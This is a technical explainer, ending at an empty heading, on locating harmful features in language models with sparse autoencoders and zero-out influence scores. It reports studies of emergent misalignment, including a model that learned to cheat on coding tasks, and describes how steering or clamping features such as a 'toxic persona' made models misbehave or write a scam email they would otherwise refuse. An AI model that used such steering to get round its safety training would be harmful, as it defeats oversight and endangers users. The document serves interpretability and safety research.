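# Locating Harmful Features in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders and Zero-Out Influence Scores

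## Sparse autoencoder features and what "harmful" can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very long dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program or a sarcastic tone. SAEs have become a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

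When a language model produces dangerous advice or hostile text, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for the internal cause. They compare feature activations on harmful and harmless material to find candidate features. Then they set each candidate to zero while the model runs and measure how far the output changes, which gives the candidate's zero-out influence score. This method requires some idea of what a feature is and what would make one harmful, and "harmful" is the harder term to define.

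### From tokens to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers often thousands long, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Attention components bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLPs, the other main component, transform the vector at each position separately. The running vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored direction for every token in its vocabulary. The resulting scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token.

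The activation h is this running vector at one layer for one token. Single neurons, the individual units inside the layers, mostly don't stand for one thing each. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by hand, and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The features also mostly didn't correspond to single neurons. For 82% of those they checked, the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

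The usual explanation is superposition. A D-dimensional space has only D exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A model that stores concepts as directions can therefore hold more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are present at once. As a result, each neuron carries a bit of many concepts. Superposition is still a hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues find it useful in practice but acknowledge that it has not been tested much.

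### Encoder, decoder and error

An SAE tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder computes an activation z_j for every feature j in the dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b) + c)

Its decoder then adds the active features up again:

ĥ = b + Σ_j z_j d_j

W_enc is a learned matrix with one row per feature, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a rule that sets most entries of z to zero. The vector d_j is the decoder direction of feature j. A feature "fires" on a token when its z_j is above zero. Whatever the sum misses is the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ, so that

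h = b + Σ_j z_j d_j + e

This last equation holds by definition, however poor the SAE is. A bad SAE simply has a large e.

SAEs differ mainly in σ. The older method uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and trains the network to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j z_j. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues multiply each z_j in the penalty by the length of d_j, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking z_j and lengthening d_j to match. The penalty reduces large activations as well as small ones, so the z_j are systematically too low, an effect known as shrinkage.

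Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. TopK reconstructs better than ReLU at equal sparsity. JumpReLU instead learns a threshold θ_j for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero, while the training loss penalizes the number of active features. In tests on Google's Gemma 2 9B, *Jumping Ahead* (2024) found that JumpReLU's reconstructions were as good as TopK's or better at the same sparsity. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose JumpReLU for their SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, partly because it lets the number of active features vary from token to token. The choice matters when interpreting activations, since a feature under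 TopK can drop to zero merely because others grew.

In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, an average of fewer than 300 features fired per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, which may leave up to 35% in e. Gao and colleagues measured how such a gap affects behaviour by replacing activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common metric, which compares the damage with that from zeroing the whole residual stream. Zeroing the stream breaks the model completely, so almost any SAE scores well on this metric.

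For this reason, careful removal experiments subtract z_j d_j from h and leave the error in place, rather than running the model on ĥ. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) does this so that inserting the SAE does not itself alter the output.

### An example with three features

A small example has a two-dimensional residual stream and an SAE with three features: medicine, with d_1 = (1, 0); poisoning, with d_2 = (0, 1); and cooking, with d_3 = (−0.8, −0.6). Three directions cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions, so the features are in superposition. The encoder's rows equal the decoder directions, b is zero, and every entry of c is −0.2.

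The token "dose" in a crime novel has activation h = (3.1, 1.8). Before σ, the encoder gives 2.9 for medicine, 1.6 for poisoning and −3.76 for cooking. ReLU turns these into z = (2.9, 1.6, 0). The reconstruction is (2.9, 1.6), so the error is (0.2, 0.2). Setting the poisoning feature to zero subtracts 1.6 × d_2 from h and leaves (3.1, 0.2). The medicine component is unchanged, and the remaining 0.2 along the poisoning direction is the part of h that the reconstruction missed.

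If we replace ReLU with JumpReLU and set the threshold to 2, the poisoning value of 1.6 is below the threshold, so z = (2.9, 0, 0) and the error e becomes (0.2, 1.8). The language model is unchanged, and h has the same component along the poisoning direction as before. But the feature is now off, so removing it subtracts nothing and its influence score is exactly zero, which means a feature-by-feature search cannot find what is in e.

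### Splitting and absorption

Even a concept that the SAE captures may be split across several features. In feature splitting, a concept that has a single feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their SAE with 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fires on tokens starting with a capital "L". Splitting makes a concept harder to remove, because removing one of eleven related features leaves the other ten in place. It is less of a problem for someone who only wants to read the features, since each one is still recognisable.

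Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature that looked like a detector for tokens starting with "S". It scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Yet it did not fire on the token "short", where a feature specific to that word fired instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S information. Ablation confirmed this, since removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, and the effect vanished once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

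The sparsity rule causes this absorption. Every token "short" also starts with "S", so a full description needs two active features. An SAE that adds the S direction to the "short" feature needs only one and reconstructs equally well. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four invented concepts in a 50-dimensional space. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the general concept's feature stopped firing wherever the specific one fired, and the specific feature's direction became the sum of the two concepts' directions. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, and they found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, at every size and sparsity level they tried.

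Harmful concepts form hierarchies too. A feature that everyone has labelled "poisons" could fail to activate on one particular poison because a feature for that substance has absorbed the general direction. Someone who trusted the label would then look at the wrong feature. A larger dictionary would not fix this. He et al. found that, on attention outputs, their SAEs with 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less stably than those with 16,000, and they suspect that feature splitting and absorption are the cause.

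### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024, and a version appeared on arXiv only in May 2026. The model it studied is long out of date, but the paper set the pattern for later searches. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer. The largest had about 34 million features, of which roughly 65% never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Among the rest, they found features for security holes and backdoors in code, slurs, bias, sycophancy, deception, power-seeking, scam emails and biological weapons.

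Templeton and colleagues then clamped some of these features, which means they held the activation at a chosen value throughout a run. With the unsafe-code feature at five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow. With the scam-email feature at ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write. These results clearly show that clamping a feature can change what the model writes, but they are much weaker evidence about what the model does without clamping. Templeton and colleagues also pushed a hate-speech feature to twenty times its maximum, and they note that the resulting tirade does not mean the model would talk like this in normal use.

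They wrote that the features seemed plausibly useful for safety, but that the study did not show that any of them were. They also warned against reading much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

### Three things "harmful feature" can mean

That warning applies to much more than lies. People call a feature harmful because it fires on harmful content, because it makes harmful output more likely, or because it grew stronger in a model that misbehaved. Reading the texts on which a feature fires can show that it fires on harmful content. Showing that it makes harmful output more likely requires an intervention, and showing that it grew stronger requires comparing activations between two models.

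These properties need not coincide in an SAE. A feature's encoder row determines when it fires, and its decoder direction, a separate set of weights, determines what it adds to the residual stream. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes separate lists of the tokens that tend to switch a feature on and the tokens whose logits it raises. A feature may also redirect attention between positions, which neither list shows.

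Sometimes all three properties occur together. The best example comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious on unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after such training and found a "toxic persona" feature that activates most strongly on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activations (steering) made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in the feature's activation after fine-tuning was enough to separate aligned from misaligned models without error among the fine-tuned models they examined.

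Wang and colleagues selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activations had grown most, then used steering to find the ten with the strongest control over misalignment. Several of those ten fire on satire, fan fiction or scathing reviews.

A feature can represent harmful content without causing harmful output. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, one feature fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for instructions to make an illegal drug and estimated which features most supported the word "cannot" at the start of its reply. This feature ranked first, so on that prompt it was helping the model refuse. The evidence covers one word of one answer, and the study did not include a misbehaving model for comparison, so it does not show whether the feature grows in one.

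*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) describes the reverse case. It fine-tuned four open models on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on good advice. Feature 3993 of Gemma 3 27B fires on instructions to adopt a persona, role or style, which are mostly innocent, yet steering an aligned model with it made 11.67% of the answers misaligned. The feature strengthened in the models trained on bad legal and medical advice but weakened in the one trained on bad security advice, so a search of the security model for strengthened features would have missed it. Subtracting the feature's direction in that model still cut the misalignment rate from 27.08% to 11.25%.

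*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) reports a similar gap between the text that activates a feature and the output the feature promotes. Of all the features tested, the one that steers the model most strongly toward misalignment fires most on long passages of political argument.

Growth alone is the least informative of the three. Vetter and colleagues sorted by hand the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most had no visible connection with alignment and instead tracked conversation structure, prompt layout or particular tokens. To test whether such features had any effect on alignment, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 random features each from the same pool of shifted features. The highest misalignment rate each random feature produced without making the model incoherent averaged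 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen. For features the researchers had picked for their meaning, the averages were 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28%, respectively, though only about one in five of these features produced misalignment.

Some features strongly affect harmful behaviour without being harmful in any of these senses. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examines the features that weakened most after training on bad advice. The one that weakened most fires on plain explanatory writing and on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it brought the misalignment score of every misaligned model below 1%. Many of the best features of this kind did little when the researchers steered the original model against them, which suggests that they protect against misalignment rather than drive it. Zeroing is a poor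 way to find such a feature in the misaligned model, because the weaker the feature has become there, the less zeroing removes.

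## Finding candidates by comparing activations

An SAE can have millions of features, and testing each by removal would take at least one extra run of the model per feature. Researchers therefore select candidates first by recording activations on two sets of material, one with the harmful behaviour and one without. They rank the features by differential activation, the difference in a feature's activation between the two sets. A feature can rank highly because of any difference between the sets, including one unrelated to harm.

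### What each contrast holds fixed

The easiest comparison is between one model's activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, but the two sets of prompts usually differ in topic, length and format as well as in harm. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, avoided part of this problem by drawing all their prompts from a set of 7,745 risky questions about technology and labelling each one by whether a panel of language models judged the model's answer harmful. These labels are closer to the model's behaviour, but topic can still confound the comparison. If a model answers questions about drones carelessly and questions about viruses carefully, a feature that responds to drones will predict harmful answers.

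Comparing harmful and acceptable completions of the same prompt keeps both the model and the request constant. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled a misaligned model until they had 35 such pairs, and collected 148 more from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. This method only works for prompts that sometimes get a harmful completion and sometimes an acceptable one. A plain comparison of activations also can't use the prompt's tokens, because a language model processes text from left to right and its activations on the prompt are the same whichever completion follows. It has to use the completions' tokens, and because the completions contain different words, features that merely register a violent word will rank alongside features that led the model to write it.

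Model diffing compares two models' activations on the same text. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. For their baseline, Vetter and colleagues instead used a copy fine-tuned on good answers from the same domain, to cancel out changes that any medical or legal fine-tuning would cause. Both approaches require two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves, and an SAE that fits both. Wang and colleagues caution that longer fine-tuning might change a model too much for a standard SAE.

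### Three ranking formulas

Suppose each text gives one activation z_j for feature j, and a label y that is 1 for the harmful set and 0 for the other. In model diffing, y says which model produced the activation. The most common score is the difference of means:

Δ_j = mean(z_j | y = 1) − mean(z_j | y = 0)

The difference in firing frequency ignores how strongly the feature fires:

F_j = P(z_j > 0 | y = 1) − P(z_j > 0 | y = 0)

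Upadhyaya and Sikdar used mutual information, which measures how much knowing z_j reduces uncertainty about the label. Mutual information is never negative, so they gave it the sign of the mean difference:

S_j = sign(Δ_j) · Σ p(z_j, y) log [ p(z_j, y) / (p(z_j) p(y)) ]

The sum is over all values of z_j and y. With base-2 logarithms and two sets of equal size, S_j ranges from −1 to 1 bit and is zero if the feature carries no information about the label.

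The formulas can rank features differently. Δ_j favours features with large activations, so one that rises from 50 to 55 outranks one that rises from 0 to 4. F_j would detect the second feature but would miss one that fires on the same texts as before at ten times the strength. S_j doesn't depend on scale, but estimating it takes more data because it uses the whole distribution of z_j. Its sign can also mislead. If a feature is moderately active on every harmful text and either silent or very active on harmless ones, it is informative, but the sign of its mean difference carries little information.

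### Last token or all tokens

A feature has an activation at each token of a text, so researchers must first reduce these to one number. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model has read the whole request and is about to answer. Wang and colleagues, like Vetter and colleagues, averaged over all tokens except those in the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

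Averaging a feature's activation over all tokens dilutes brief signals. A feature that activates at 10 on only one token of a 200-token prompt averages 0.05, while a feature that activates at 0.5 on every token averages 0.5. Taking the maximum instead ranks the first feature higher. All-token averages therefore suit features that track a property of a long passage, such as a sarcastic tone. Many of the features that Wang and colleagues found are of this kind. The last token is better for finding features that represent the model's overall assessment of a request, but it misses any feature that only becomes active during the answer.

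The choice of layer also matters. Upadhyaya and Sikdar looked at the last prompt token and found almost no information about the harmfulness of the answer in early layers and the most in late ones, with a few exceptions in Llama's middle layers. Vetter and colleagues averaged over all tokens and found the clearest persona features in the middle layers. Early layers mostly gave features for prompt structure, and later layers gave features for output structure. The two studies measured different things, so there is probably no single best layer to search.

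### When a topic word tops the list

Suppose a researcher collects 100 harmful prompts, most of them about poisoning someone with medicine, and 100 harmless prompts from a general collection of instructions. One SAE feature responds to names of medicines and has activation 4 whenever it fires. Another responds to an intent to harm someone and has activation 3 whenever it fires. The medicine feature fires on 90 of the harmful prompts and 5 of the harmless ones, so Δ = 0.90 × 4 − 0.05 × 4 = 3.4. The intent feature fires on 70 of the harmful prompts and 2 of the harmless ones, so its Δ is 2.04. The medicine feature is also higher on the other two scores.

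The researcher then pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one that keeps the medicine and most of the wording. For example, the harmless version of "How much of this sleeping pill would kill my roommate?" is "How much of this sleeping pill is safe for my roommate?" The medicine feature now fires equally often on harmful and harmless prompts, so it is no longer a candidate.

| Harmless set | Feature | Fires on harmful | Fires on harmless | Δ_j | F_j | S_j (bits) |
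|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | Medicine names | 90 | 5 | 3.40 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| General prompts | Intent to harm | 70 | 2 | 2.04 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Matched partners | Medicine names | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched partners | Intent to harm | 70 | 6 | 1.92 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Matching each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one filters out only the features that respond to what the two prompts share. A feature for the word "kill" would still rank high if only the harmful prompts contained that word. Filtering it out requires harmless prompts that also contain "kill".

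In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. One of the features that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks, which appeared only in the Alpaca set because every harmful example was an instruction. The researchers then made the formatting of the two sets more alike and added harder harmless examples, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text.

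Some confounds lie in the model itself, so rewriting the prompts may not remove them. Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied eight languages and found that safety-related features in the late layers of Llama and Qwen had decoder directions close to those of features for the prompt's language. Zeroing the safety-related features changed how often the answers were harmful, but it could also change the answers' language.

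### OpenAI's search for persona features

The best-known use of model diffing is OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active per token. They chose the base model, which had no chat training, because they expected the concepts behind the broad misbehaviour to form during pre-training. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on insecure code and on bad advice in eight domains, such as health, law and car maintenance.

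The researchers gave each model 44 open-ended prompts, including a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. They averaged each feature's activation over tokens and prompts and subtracted the original model's average. They then ranked the features by the average of these increases over nine misaligned models, one for code and one for each kind of advice.

Wang and colleagues then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features at a strength of 0.4, measured in units of the typical size of an activation at that layer. They kept the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and tested each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, they reported the result at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect, though it ranked only tenth by increase in activation. The other nine of the ten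 strongest features ranked between 31st and 573rd by that measure, so a shortlist of 100 would have missed six of them.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering against the toxic persona feature reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, almost completely in the one trained on insecure code but less so in the one trained on bad legal information. The summary calls steering a "blunt instrument" because strengths high enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short.

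Other tests support the feature's name. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, and persona jailbreaks do so by assigning the model a new character. Wang and colleagues used the feature's peak activation to tell persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests, with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak, with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering with the feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did.

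The study also suggests why narrow training strengthens such a feature. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o, with no other change, made the model better at predicting every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost all the good-advice ones. A stronger toxic persona therefore directly helps the model fit bad advice during fine-tuning, and it also leads to broader misbehaviour.

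The feature's activation can rise before misbehaviour is visible. With 5% bad training data, it had already risen substantially while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The feature was also more active than before in a separate model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

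These results relied on prompts already known to bring out the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data, as an auditor might have to. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features 45th, 47th and 73rd, but two of the ten strongest features fell out of the top 1,000. They describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew of the misbehaviour, a grader model could detect it easily, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

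### Features that weaken

A list of the features whose activations increased most leaves out those whose activations fell, including a feature for explanatory writing that protects against misalignment. OpenAI found this feature, which it calls the "assistant persona" feature, by steering the misaligned models with each of the 1,000 features that had weakened most, at a strength of 0.4. Steering with several of the others also restored aligned behaviour but made the models less coherent, while steering with the assistant persona feature kept incoherent answers below 1%.

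Seven of the ten best features in this group concern explanations, advice or the answers in question-and-answer text, which is consistent with a model trained to be a helpful assistant. The others include one for sad news and one for legal and financial documents. In OpenAI's interpretation, training on bad advice both strengthens a harmful persona and weakens the default one. Finding features for both personas requires taking candidates from both ends of the ranking.

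### The 2026 replication

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in their four open models, using public SAEs. They asked every fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. A judge model scored each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers between 16.67% and 35.00% of the time. The highest rate among the copies trained on good advice was 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

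Only 7% to 27% of the features changed, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. In all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay grew stronger, while features for refusal, crisis support, empathy and the assistant's identity weakened. These results broadly match what OpenAI found in GPT-4o, although the four models are much smaller and their SAEs were trained by other groups.

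Vetter and colleagues then read descriptions of the features that had changed most, picked about 30 candidates per model, and steered the aligned copies with these candidates. They limited incoherent answers to 10%.

| Model | Features in the SAE | Highest misalignment after fine-tuning | Highest misalignment from steering one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 35.00% | 62.08% |
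| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 27.50% | 35.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 27.08% | 24.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131,000 | 26.67% | 16.25% |

The steering figures are somewhat inflated, since each is the best result from dozens of features at several strengths. But this selection can't explain the 62% figure. The feature that produced it activates on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o.

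The increase in a feature's activation did not predict how well it steered the model. The features that caused the most misalignment were also not always the best ones to suppress. Suppressing the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore alignment across all three domains, while suppressing another Gemma 2 feature brought misalignment close to 1% across them. Strengthening features whose activation had fallen was similarly effective. A feature for statements about the assistant's role cut misalignment in the medical Llama model from 22.92% to 1.67%, and one for polite uncertainty cut it in the medical Gemma 2 model from 27.50% to 1.25%. Comparing activations is therefore useful for shortlisting features but poor for ranking them, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that it can miss causal features.

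### False discoveries

With a large dictionary, some features will differ between two sets by chance. If a researcher tests 2.1 million features and accepts a 1% risk of error on each, about 21,000 useless features could pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) proposes using a statistical method called knockoffs to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of useless features among those selected.

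A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature. The copies have the same correlations as the originals, but the procedure that generates them never uses the labels, so they carry no information about the labels beyond what the originals already contain. Enkhbayar trains one classifier on the originals and the copies together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. If β_j is the weight of feature j and β̃_j the weight of its copy, the score is

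W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with scores below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have scores above t. The method picks the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of features with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept.

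Enkhbayar tried this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Of the 512 features tested, 129 passed at q = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11)/129 is about 0.09 and a twelfth feature would raise the ratio above 0.1.

The method can't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about three quarters of the features tested carry no real signal. A feature can miss the threshold because its signal is weak, or because another feature carries the same information, which feature splitting makes likely. The paper also calls features with strongly negative scores misleading, but useless features get some negative scores by chance, and the method relies on this.

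The procedure has other limits when searching for harmful features. Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, and a feature for a rare kind of harm might never be among them. The copies come from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE activations are often exactly zero, so the guarantee is only approximate. Most importantly, knockoffs protect against chance correlations but not against bad data. The question-mark feature that Smith and colleagues found would pass easily because it did predict the label.

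More prompts don't solve the problem in model diffing either, because the difference between the models may be a quirk of one training run. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging over nine fine-tuned models. Vetter and colleagues used only one random seed but prioritized features that appeared in the rankings for several domains.

### Comparison with linear probes

A researcher who wants to recognise harmful intent may be able to use a linear probe instead of an SAE. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation h, using weights learned from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues compared such probes with SAE features on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They counted a harmful request as harmful even if the jailbreak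 made the model comply.

The linear probe did better on the new data than the SAE classifiers. Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns. The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Classifiers with about 20 features did fit it, but they lost more accuracy on the new data. Choosing those features by difference of means or by penalised regression made little difference. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

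Reconstruction error is part of the explanation. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new data. The features were therefore missing some of the information that generalises best. Another possible cause is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts. They could not tell how much each cause contributed. The comparison and similar results from other groups led their team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

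They concede that the test was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had used SAE features to find the question marks and other formatting differences, and the linear probe then benefited from the cleaned data. They add that other researchers have found such patterns by simpler means, such as looking at the texts on which a linear probe scores highest.

The main defence of SAEs is that they help when nobody knows what to look for. A linear probe needs labels for a concept someone has already named, whereas Wang and colleagues used SAEs to get a list of hypotheses from a misbehaving model. The list included sarcasm, which is not an obvious guess for a model trained on insecure code. They report making faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods for finding directions in activations. They base this on their experience of one project and did not measure the difference, but the task was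 different from the one on which SAEs lost to linear probes.

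## Computing the zero-out influence score

A shortlist made by comparing activations can include many features that have no effect on what the model writes, so the next step is to remove each one and measure the change in the output. Let M be a number computed from the output that rises as the output becomes more harmful, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. The zero-out influence score of feature j is then

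S_j = M(h) − M(h − z_j d_j)

M(h) comes from the intact run, and M(h − z_j d_j) comes from a run without the feature's contribution to the activation. A positive score means the feature supports the harmful output, because the output is less harmful without it, and a negative score means the feature suppresses it. Papers differ in their sign convention. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, subtract the intact value from the ablated one, so a feature that supports an output has a negative score in their results.

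### The procedure

For a fixed set of prompts and completions, the calculation has six steps:

1. Run the language model on a prompt followed by its completion. Store the activation h at the SAE's layer for every token, and compute M.
2. Encode each h with the SAE and note the tokens where feature j fires.
3. Subtract z_j d_j from h at those tokens.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited activations and compute M again.
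5. Subtract the new value of M from the old one.
6. Repeat for every prompt and average the differences.

The layers before the SAE don't have to run again, because the edit can't affect them. For the same reason, removing the feature at one token doesn't change its activation at later tokens of a fixed text. But if the model generates its own answer, the removal can change which tokens it produces, so researchers have to encode and subtract again at every new token.

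Suppose a user asks a model whether to stop taking a heart medicine, and the harmful answer is "Yes". In the intact run, the log-probability of "Yes" is −1.2, which is a probability of 0.30. With the feature set to zero, the log-probability falls to −1.9, a probability of 0.15. The score is −1.2 − (−1.9) = 0.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A score of 0.7 means that removing the feature cuts the probability to about half, since e^(−0.7) is about 0.5.

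A score of 0.7 nats means that the probability halved, whatever its starting value. Even a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 gets this score, although the model would almost never have given that answer anyway. It therefore helps to report the intact probability next to the score.

### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error

Careful removal experiments leave the reconstruction error in place. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) encodes the activation, zeroes the chosen features, decodes the rest and adds the original error back. For a single feature, the result is

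(ĥ − z_j d_j) + e = h − z_j d_j

which is the same as subtracting the feature's contribution from h directly.

The alternative is to splice the SAE into the model, so that the later layers receive the reconstruction ĥ in place of h. GradSAE, the method in *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), does this. The intact run then has to use ĥ as well, and the score becomes M(ĥ) − M(ĥ − z_j d_j). Comparing the ablated run with M(h) instead would add the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error, M(h) − M(ĥ), to every feature's score. If splicing alone lowers the log-probability of the harmful answer from −1.2 to −1.5, a feature with no effect would score 0.3.

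Even with the right baseline, the two versions can give different results. The reconstruction error often contains some of the same concept as the feature, as in the poisoning example, where 0.2 remained along the poisoning direction. The later layers can still use that remainder if researchers keep the error. Splicing discards it before the feature is removed, so the later layers may depend more on the feature than they normally would.

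### One token or all of them

Researchers must also choose the tokens at which to remove the feature. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, removed features only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. This isolates what the feature contributes to the answer at that position, but it misses features that affect the answer through earlier tokens, because attention in the later layers can still use information from those tokens.

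Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, instead removed features at every token except the first. They point out that a prediction based only on a feature's activation at the last token will be zero if the feature never fires there, even if it has an effect through earlier tokens. A score computed only at the last token misses such effects too.

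Something similar happens in image models, which have positions in the picture instead of tokens. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested eight features of an aircraft classifier. Zeroing a feature only at the position where it fired most strongly had almost no effect on the output. Zeroing it at every position had a larger effect for some features, but never changed the predicted aircraft.

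Zeroing a feature at every token can give it a high score for a reason that has little to do with harm. For example, removing a feature for medicine names from the whole prompt may erase the information about which medicine the user asked about, which makes the harmful answer less likely. Comparing the all-token score with one computed by zeroing the feature only from the last prompt token onward can help separate this effect from the feature's contribution to harm, since the second version leaves most of the prompt untouched.

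### Signed and absolute averages

A feature can support the harmful answer on some prompts and oppose it on others. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the probability of "Turkish" was 0.349. Removing one feature raised it to 0.403, a score of −0.14 nats. The feature had made the correct answer less likely, even though it was active on a prompt about the right topic.

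If a feature scores 0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, its signed average is zero and its average absolute score is 0.5. The signed average measures whether the feature promotes harm overall, which is usually what researchers want to know. The average absolute score is useful for finding features whose effect depends on context, but it doesn't distinguish features that promote harm from those that prevent it. Small random effects also inflate it because they no longer cancel.

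Shu and colleagues keep only features with a positive influence. This is reasonable for finding the features behind an answer the model gave, but in a search for harmful features it would discard those that restrain the model, which someone trying to make the model safer would also want to know about.

### Features that rarely fire

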